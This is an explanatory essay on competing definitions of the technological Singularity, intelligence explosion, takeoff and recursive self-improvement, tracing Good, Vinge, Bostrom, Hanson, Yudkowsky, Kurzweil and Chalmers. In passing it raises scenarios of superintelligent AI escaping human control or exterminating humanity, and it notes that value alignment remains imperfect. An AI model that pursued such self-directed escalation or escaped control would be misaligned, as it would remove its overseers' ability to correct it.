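# Must recursive self-improvement be a discrete event, and how should the technological Singularity be defined?

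## What do "Singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" mean?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition after which technology changes human life so fast or so deeply that the world no longer resembles the one before it. In most accounts the cause is artificial intelligence (AI), as machines come to outthink people and then build still better machines. Mathematicians were already discussing an approaching break in the 1950s. The word became popular after 1983, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it for a point beyond which people cannot foresee events, but its meaning has never settled. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, some versions stress the acceleration of technology, some a feedback loop of self-improvement, and some the impossibility of knowing what a much greater intelligence would do.

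"Intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" are narrower terms, and people often use them as if they meant the same as "Singularity". They have separate origins.

### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a secondhand account of a conversation with John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped design early computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute written after his death, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

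Later writers have sometimes read a lot into this one sentence from a long obituary. It contains no date and nothing about thinking machines or self-improvement. The sentence before it is about von Neumann's fear that civilisation might one day stop valuing abstract science. It is also unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity".

Both men knew "essential singularity" as a technical term from complex analysis. It is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so that it approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam may have had this meaning in mind, because a page later he compares von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from history to "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique for extending a function beyond its original domain. In that case, the remark would be more about the failure of extrapolation than about infinite speed. But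 Ulam did not explain the metaphor, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had run into a limit on safety, though not on progress itself, because the planet is finite. For about two centuries, industry had always had more geographical and political room to expand into, and that room was running out. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge judged that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress and not of superhuman intellect, which seems a fair reading.

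### Good's argument

The argument about machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set it out in a few lines, which come apart into these steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of those intellectual activities.
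3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step needs another premise, because the definition implies only that the machine is a better designer than any person, not that it can design a machine better than itself. The missing premise is that people built the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer has room to improve on their work. The same reasoning applies to later rounds if each new machine is also a better designer and better designs remain to be found. But it doesn't establish how large each gain will be, and a series of improvements can go on forever while each one is smaller than the last.

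The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that the famous passage only implies the fourth step. Ord (2026) spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and each should be more capable than its maker, including at AI research. Good's abstract comes closer to stating this repetition, forecasting that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". Good concluded that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

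Good had been writing about the idea for more than a decade before his famous version, and the earlier versions contain details that it lacks. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, described a milestone but not yet an explosion. He thought the threshold between machines inferior to people and machines superior to them was probably the point where a machine could do its own programming.

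Good introduced the idea of an explosion in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. Once its owners used it to do so, an "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

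The lecture then makes a separate claim about speed. Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a "critical size". If so, only a very short period would separate a world with no very good machine from a world with "a great many exceedingly good ones". The suddenness of this transition depends on his guess about how large a useful brain must be. Good wanted more research on ordinary computers to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

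Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a series of increasingly intelligent machines. The hard part would be building one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby could probably then be built for many times the expense, and one that matched or surpassed the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, and medicine would make giant strides every month. In a note, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition compares the speed of development with the past, but doesn't specify when the development would happen or how long it would last.

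He thought that if several machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they counted as one machine or several. He supposed that an American and a Russian machine would probably decide to connect themselves to each other. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

In the 1962 essay, Good also allowed that a brain with too many neurons might run into organisational problems that nobody could solve, much as firms and countries can grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but if it did have one, he looked to specially bred human geniuses for the explosion instead. An editor added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

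Danaylov (2012) notes in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* that Good never used the term "Singularity", and that Vinge later applied it to what Good had called an intelligence explosion. Writers have conflated the two ideas ever since. For example, *AI singularity explained*, Shivam's newspaper guide from July 2026, credits Good with describing the "singularity" itself.

### Loops, explosions and takeoffs

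A microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker squeals because of a feedback loop. The microphone picks up a faint hum, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker sends it back to the microphone, so the sound grows with each pass. If someone turns the amplifier down, the loop is still there, but each pass returns less than it took in, and the hum dies away. At full volume, the squeal grows only until the amplifier reaches its maximum power.

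Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. The gains may explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. Other writers define RSI much more narrowly. For Shivam, it means a machine that improves its own successor with no human directing the work, and a system either does this or does not.

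The choice between these usages affects whether RSI could begin on a particular day. RSI has already begun in a small way under the broad usage, since Ord counts using AI to help write code for new AI systems as a minor example. Under the narrow usage, it starts when the last human stops directing the work.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement whose gains compound into a very fast rise in capability. An AI system could be part of a self-improvement loop that never produces such a rise, just as a microphone and speaker can form a loop without screeching when the amplifier is turned down.

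Superintelligence, the end point of a takeoff, is an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields it must excel in. Bostrom deliberately left its physical form open. It could be one digital computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue, so it need not be in one place. The definition also doesn't specify how a superintelligence comes about.

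Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft takeoff lasts years or more. Both terms refer only to speed, whatever the cause. AISafety.info notes that a hard takeoff could happen without recursive self-improvement if ordinary human work on AI produced a large enough leap. A takeoff is local if it stays inside one system or project while the rest of the world changes little.

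Many writers say "slow" and "fast" instead of "soft" and "hard", which has caused a lot of confusion because a process can be smooth throughout and still become very fast. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says people have wasted a great deal of time arguing past each other over this, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" for the shape of the curve. In mathematics, a "singularity" in a growth curve is a date before which the quantity would pass every finite level. Ord uses the word only in this sense.

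### What "discrete event" can mean

People who call the Singularity an event may be claiming any of three things: that it is abrupt, that it is datable (it has identifiable start and end points), or that it is local (it happens in one place).

An epidemic is also a feedback loop, since everyone who catches the disease can pass it on, and it shows that a process can have some of these properties without others. Suppose a new strain of influenza spreads around the world in a few months. The epidemic is abrupt, because hospitals that were quiet one week are full three weeks later, but it is not local. It also has no obvious starting date. Doctors may never find the first patient, and they could as reasonably count from the first cluster of cases or from the week when infections began to double. It has no clear end either, because cases decline gradually and the strain may return every winter.

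A skin infection might persist at a low level in a single prison for years without anyone knowing when it arrived. Such an infection is local, but neither abrupt nor datable. A vaccination campaign that runs in every country for twenty years, from an official opening day to a recorded last case, is datable without being abrupt or local.

Whether a change is abrupt also depends on the timescale used for comparison. Three weeks is sudden for a hospital manager but long compared with the hours a virus takes to reproduce. Good called a development explosive relative to the past speed of science, so a change could be explosive in his sense and still take a decade.

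Discussions of AI tend to combine these senses. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a "seed AI" that makes a smarter version of itself, which makes a smarter one still, with each cycle faster than the last, until it reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. He called this scenario "the singularity hypothesis". He contrasted a transition that is "abrupt and singular" with one that is "more gradual and multi-polar", meaning spread across many centres of power. This contrast pairs suddenness with a single location and slowness with many. But a sudden change could conceivably happen in many places at once, or a slow one inside a single laboratory. A project might also have exact records of when its own system began to improve itself, even if historians could not agree on when the wider change began.

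These distinctions took on some practical importance in July 2026, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that the Singularity had arrived, as ABC News reported. Others in the industry disagreed, but TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) observed that the two sides had no shared definition to argue from. The disagreement involves a question of fact, which is whether a loop of self-improvement forces the change to be abrupt, datable or local. It also involves a question of definition, which is whether any of those properties should be part of what "Singularity" means.

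## How have the main writers defined the Singularity?

Nearly everyone who has defined the Singularity since 1993 has borrowed from Vernor Vinge or argued with him. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He called this event the Singularity because people would have to discard their old models and "a new reality rules". He listed four ways it might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks and their users might do so together. Interfaces with computers might become so close that users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human mind. His definition therefore doesn't require AI or a single machine in one place, and he thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely the easier route.

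Vinge's essay also discusses when the event would come and how fast, nearly always as something he expected. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps "in the blink of an eye".

He was less settled about the essence of the Singularity. In one passage it is superhumanity, without which people would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In another, it is an "intellectual runaway", in which superhuman minds create still greater ones at shorter and shorter intervals. Superhumanity could occur without a runaway if engineers built a superhuman machine, but neither they nor the machine ever managed to build a better one.

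### Vinge's two points and Hanson's complaint

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson tried to put the idea in a form people could criticise. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) describes inviting 34 people, including I. J. Good, to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

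During this argument, Vinge (1998) reduced his idea to two claims in *Singularity: Vinge responds*. The first is that the creation of superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that such an intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This version drops the runaway and no longer says how fast things would move once the first superhuman intelligence exists.

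The message is one of fifteen selected from the discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Further down, Vinge sorted the possible futures into three: no Singularity (or none that anyone recognises), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He therefore counted a slow Singularity as a Singularity. He thought the most likely future was a very hard takeoff spread across many small networked systems. The next most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity.

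Hanson gave up his assumption that Vinge had a specific concept in mind. The Singularity now seemed to him to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but they were not part of the concept, and Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend them.

In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) argued that the dispute over Vinge's view is mostly about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept superhuman AI, and a world that we can hardly imagine, if our descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge's view was radical because Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that.

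The complaint is a little unfair, since Vinge had given an argument for speed, though only by analogy. He reasoned that natural selection has to try out each change in the real world, while people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, so machines that run such trials faster still should speed up progress again. Hanson took this to mean that progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became far faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

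Hanson's summary, however, describes Vinge's concept fairly accurately. It is less clear that this counts against the concept, because Hanson wanted a forecast he could test, and a definition does not have to contain one.

A definition based on superhuman intelligence has a different weakness, because people must agree on what counts as superhuman. Damien Sullivan, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Companies already do things too big for any one mind. If that counts as superhuman, the Singularity "happened already", or we are in the middle of it.

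Vinge's essay offers a partial answer to Sullivan. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly" superhuman and reserved "strong" superhumanity for a difference in kind. His example was a dog's mind, which would probably never arrive at a human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years. One could similarly argue that a company is only a large amount of well-organised human thought. But Vinge did not insist on strong superhumanity. He wrote in 1998 that with uploads, which are human minds copied into computers and run faster, a form of superhumanity would exist as far as the outside world was concerned.

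### Bostrom's three claims

Nick Bostrom was among the thirteen commenters. In his contribution, which appears in the version of the discussion published by Brin and colleagues, he found at least three different things that people call the Singularity:

- Verticality: a point in time at which technology begins to develop extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
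- Unpredictability: a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom also calls this a prediction horizon.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If superhuman AI arrives and technology advances rapidly, but people can still predict a fair amount, one could say that there was no Singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this choice "purely verbal", but he wanted it settled so that people would not talk past one another.

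Vinge answered that Verticality is just "a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. This makes speed a prediction about the Singularity rather than part of its definition, which is consistent with his two points.

Bostrom's examples suggest that he wanted the definition to require some speed. He did not think a singularity would occur in a world with mature nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by today's standards, but complex products would still be very hard to design, and it would presumably take several years before nanotechnology made most things. He thought a singularity might still occur in a world with superintelligence but no nanotechnology, because important features of the world could change radically "in a very short time".

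The philosopher Max More made speed a firmer part of his definition. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he thought that great improvements on it might take years, decades or even centuries. He wrote that this would be rapid by historical standards, but he expected a "surge" rather than "a discontinuous singularity". On Vinge's two points, More's surge is a Singularity with a soft takeoff, so the two men could have seen the same events and disagreed about whether the Singularity had happened. The question is verbal, as Bostrom said, but a great many apparent disagreements about the future depend on it.

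### Sandberg's versions

Anders Sandberg, another of the commenters, divided the idea differently, into three. The Australian writer Damien Broderick reported his scheme in the discussion, and Brin and colleagues reprint it. In the Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable by augmenting or uploading themselves. The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to level off. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can't predict or understand much because things have become too strange. The Wall resembles the Transcension only because of our ignorance, and it doesn't imply that anybody has become godlike.

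The Inflexion Point fits badly with the popular picture, since it puts the Singularity at the start of a slowdown. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the usual equation for such a curve. If X is the amount of knowledge, K the most that anyone could ever know and r a constant, then

X′(t) = r(K − X)X.

Growth is nearly exponential at first, fastest when X reaches half of K, and slower from then on. This version of the Singularity has an exact date, although nothing sudden happens on it. People could calculate the date in advance only if they knew K. Otherwise, they would have to wait until progress had visibly slowed to identify it.

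By 2009, Sandberg had found nine meanings of the term in the literature. One is a shift to a new form of organisation, comparable to the evolution of multicellular life. Another is a crisis that comes when society grows too interconnected and unstable to go on as before. He also lists progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. Few if any writers think this plausible, though *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses it as its "strong" definition. Sandberg complains that people have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assumed the word must refer to something infinite.

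He treated the properties of a discrete event separately from all nine definitions. A singularity could be local or global, and it could happen on the timescale of computers, human lives or history. He also noted confusion over whether the important thing was a point-like event, its uniqueness in history, the whole process or the long trend behind it.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, took part in the 1998 discussion and at that time defined the Singularity by runaway positive feedback. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk, he sorted the field into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

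| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. | Vinge |
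| Intelligence explosion | Minds that are smarter than ours can make minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superhuman levels before it meets physical limits. | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology brings smarter minds sooner, those minds can work on improving intelligence, and a world they shape would be strange to us.

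The strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event-horizon claim implies that the forecaster cannot know what 2099 will be like, because that would mean outguessing a superhuman mind. The strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the forecast is far too slow, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons. These two claims also conflict, because a confident account of how far and how fast superhuman minds will improve themselves is itself a prediction about superhuman minds.

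Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when writers mixed the schools together. He also dismissed the Inflexion Point, which he knew from an old Extropian list of frequently asked questions. He wrote that it contained no argument and gave no reason, apart from the definition itself, to care about that moment. This test is fair for a theory but severe for a definition, which only has to identify something. It also shows that his schools are theories about what will happen. All three core claims could be true of the same series of events, and someone who accepted one school's claim would still have to decide which part of the series to call the Singularity.

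Other writers have deliberately combined the elements. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) concluded that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of this century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and defined it as the combination of the three. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) describes the singularity hypothesis as predicting a "fundamental discontinuity" in history, after which humanity's fate depends mostly on how it interacts with artificial agents. Both include discontinuity in the definition. A smooth transition from human-level AI to superintelligence over forty years would therefore not be a Singularity under Eden's definition, but it would be under Vinge's two points.

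### Kurzweil and the economists

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology would change so fast, and with such deep effects, that it would transform human life irreversibly. Superhuman intelligence matters greatly to his forecast, but he defined the Singularity by the pace and depth of change. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed the book among the examples of a soft takeoff and added that the exact beginning and end of such a transition might be debatable.

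The definition rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. In Sandberg's summary, evolution uses the methods that one stage produces to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially, and technology continues the process that biology began. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and a new one replaces it.

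A reference page on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk has taken place, gives Kurzweil's date for the Singularity as 2045. To get such a date from a growth curve, you have to choose a level, such as a certain amount of computing power, and find when the curve crosses it. An exponential has no special point that would mark the date, because it looks the same everywhere once you rescale it. Even if the growth rate itself grows exponentially, every quantity is still finite on every day.

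Economists have tended to look at the growth of the world economy instead. Hanson did so as early as 1998, and it made him sceptical of Vinge. He supposed that computers might come to dominate the economy while their total power kept growing at its usual rate. That would give "maybe a doubling time of every two years", he wrote in the posts by Finney and colleagues, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He also distinguished a jump in output from a rise in the growth rate. If everybody could suddenly calculate faster, certain kinds of production would become cheaper and world output would jump once, but it would not have to grow any faster afterwards.

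Hal Finney, another participant, doubted that economic growth was the right measure. He thought laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead while others held back. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice.

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson defined a singularity as a change to a much faster mode of growth. The arrivals of farming and industry were earlier cases, which makes the coming Singularity one of a series and much less mysterious. The pattern is a weak basis for prediction because it contains so few transitions. Bostrom described the same sequence of growth modes at the start of *Superintelligence* (2014) but wrote that he did not place much weight on it.

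William Nordhaus, a fellow economist, gave a similar definition in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He described the Singularity as a boundary that the economy might cross because of computing and AI, after which growth accelerates sharply. In his model, the outcome depends heavily on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs to production. He tested whether the economy showed the signs that the model predicts, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Taken together, the results suggested that the Singularity was not near. His data predate the present generation of AI, so they have little bearing on 2026, but his method still works with newer figures.

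These definitions are useful because anyone with good statistics can check whether they have been met. They also require the change to be widespread, because a takeoff inside one laboratory would not affect world output until its products reached the market. But they could miss changes that most people would consider enormous. Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities". He thought a science-fiction writer would surely call that a Singularity, even if an economist observed only a modest rise in national product.

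### Does unpredictability belong in the definition?

Vinge came to the idea partly through fiction. Writers who tried to work out in detail what technology would do for us had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. He compared the gap between us and our successors to the gap between animals and people.

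Unpredictability was the part of his concept that the commenters of 1998 attacked most often. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that anyone had made it a defining feature, because it "does tend to create a mental block". In his comment, printed by Brin and colleagues, he observed that the claim is very strong, since it means that knowledge of the world after the Singularity is impossible rather than just limited. If we believed that, we would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because we could not foresee the results of any of our actions.

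He also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that if several independent agents were competing, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Above all, he argued that people will create these minds and can influence their values, and that a very powerful agent will shape the world to suit its values. Anyone who knew those values would therefore know something about the outcome, unless the builders had made a serious mistake. That exception now looks large, because methods for giving AI systems the intended values are still imperfect. It limits what we can predict about particular systems, but it does not show that prediction is impossible in principle.

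Hanson objected to the comparison with animals. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to have no abstract understanding. People have language, general concepts and a fair amount of knowledge about how minds work, so they could understand much about minds more capable than their own. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a wall. He asked Vinge to disavow the word "unknowable", which he thought was putting intelligent people off the subject. Sandberg had already compared using the word to ending an argument by calling something the will of God.

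The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" would have to mean. Predictions are rarely certain, and a future is completely unpredictable only if we have no grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than another. Physics and the theory of computation already rule out some outcomes, even for a superintelligence. Finney made the more modest point in a post that insects know nothing of our thoughts but cope with the few aspects of our behaviour that concern them. A butterfly avoids large animals, which works quite well against people with nets, and lice thrive on us.

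Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. He still held the mild version, in which progress becomes different in kind and harder to know. Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable".

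Seven years later, Vinge still used the milder wording. He explained the word "singularity" by analogy with mathematics, where it can mean a point where some regularity is lost, without anything necessarily becoming infinite, and with physics, where it means a place where the rules change profoundly. He described what lies beyond it as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

The mild claim is much easier to believe, but it makes a poor boundary. Things can become harder to understand gradually, and how hard they are depends on who is trying to understand them. Alexander Chislenko, one of the original commenters, thought the future was already unpredictable for most people, so their Singularity had arrived. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer. Michael Lorrey argued on the mailing list that if our own intelligence grows as we approach,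 we will see further ahead, and the Singularity will always be in the future.

Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human could more accurately call the Singularity a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as that from a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, to a human being. He also doubted that the same person would still exist after the change to see what lay beyond the horizon. A child develops from a four-cell embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo moves towards its horizon.

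Unpredictability also occurs in events that nobody would call a technological Singularity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes an 1873 essay in which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", where influences too small for us to take into account have results of the greatest importance. A loose rock on a mountainside can be such a point. If unpredictability were enough for a Singularity, history would contain many of them. And if a Singularity required unpredictability, a single good forecast about life after superintelligence might show that none had taken place. Unpredictability works better as a likely consequence of superhuman intelligence, which is roughly the role it had after Vinge's concessions.

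Some writers decided that the word caused more problems than it solved. Bostrom wrote that *Superintelligence* was not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under the name, and according to AISafety.info, AI alignment researchers now rarely use the term.

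## Does a Singularity need a loop of self-improvement?

In the 1998 discussion, Vinge dropped runaway feedback from his account of the Singularity. Yudkowsky took the opposite view: "Runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity."

Yudkowsky described a slow stage, Horizon, and a fast one, Transcend. Horizon begins when the first mind with more than human ability, perhaps in only one field, starts to complicate history. Technology raises intelligence, the greater intelligence improves technology, and this loop can go on for a generation. Transcend begins when somebody writes an AI that can enhance itself. The loop then runs entirely in software, and Yudkowsky thought the whole stage might take a fraction of a second. He called these claims facts only for lack of an English word for "informed guess". Since he counted both loops as the Singularity, his definition does not make it abrupt.

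The self-enhancing program was the "seed" AI. Yudkowsky wrote that it did not have to match a person, because "An acorn is not a tree." His later work made the idea stricter. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises it as requiring that recursive self-improvement expand a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at a task. A chess program that rewrites its own code to play better chess fails this test unless it also gets better at rewriting code.

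Zhang and colleagues also use a three-level scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level covers programs that merely alter themselves, such as viruses that keep changing their code. At the middle level, a fixed procedure searches for better designs and runs into diminishing returns. The improvement procedure itself improves only at the highest level.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

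In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned the loop into a formal argument. He noted that some people use "singularity" loosely for rapid technological change with unpredictable results, and others use it strictly for speed and intelligence going to infinity. He took its core sense to be an intermediate one, an intelligence explosion through the recursive mechanism that Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

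He distinguished three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

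"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a transition lasting most of a lifetime would fit. Each premise also assumes there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine.

Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

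The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, since having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation may not be either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. This step does not require recursion, because the people who built the AI can extend the method themselves.

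The third premise introduces recursion. Chalmers argues that if the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some amount, δ, it can build a machine that exceeds it by at least δ, which can build another, and so on until the steps add up to AI++. Each step relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the increase is a ratio and each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. The length of a generation is not part of the argument. Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate assumption, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than brains.

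Chalmers also restates the argument without relying on general intelligence. This version requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. An explosion could then fail in three ways. There may be no ability that can amplify itself for long. An ability may amplify itself without improving the others, so that machines become extraordinary programmers but poor scientists. Or the machines and their makers may choose not to continue, which he thinks is the most likely obstacle.

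### Objections to the argument

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responds to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had objected that a series of increases, each much smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replies that his definitions rule this out, because every machine in his series must exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount, δ. That is correct, but one can still doubt that any machine could build the next one in the series.

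Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter. He argued that average intelligence test scores have risen for decades and human culture keeps developing, so AI++ levels of intelligence would arrive eventually anyway. Chalmers answered that test scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people at the level of AI+, but hardly people as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. In this exchange, the loop matters because it makes superintelligence arrive sooner. Hanson's slow route could in principle get there without AI.

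The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that nobody can design a mind greater than their own without complete knowledge of how their own works. Chalmers pointed out that simulated evolution and machine learning can produce abilities that the designer does not understand. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued from the theory of computation that no ordinary computer can create a machine of a more powerful class. Chalmers replied that mice and Einstein may well belong to the same class, so there is plenty of room for greater intelligence within it.

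A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument by defining a superteacher as a teacher whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could teach even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that brain capacity limits the process. Defenders of the original argument therefore have to explain why designing AI is different.

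Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might largely depend on it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) does concentrate on it. Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was that small differences between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

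Thorstad has two objections. The example comes from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show that returns would stay high over many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also argues that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything at all. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis unsupported but not refuted.

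Thorstad argues that returns are likely to fall, citing fields in which good ideas have become harder to find. From 1971 to 2014, chip makers kept doubling transistor counts every two years, but by the end they needed about eighteen times as much research to keep up that pace. This example can also support the opposite conclusion, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort.

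In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use a similar ratio for computing power per dollar. They take it as a reason to expect acceleration, because a loop speeds up if doubling its input more than doubles its output. They concede that the ratio would be lower for thinking alone, since past research also used laboratories and equipment. A loop can evidently continue even when ideas become much harder to find.

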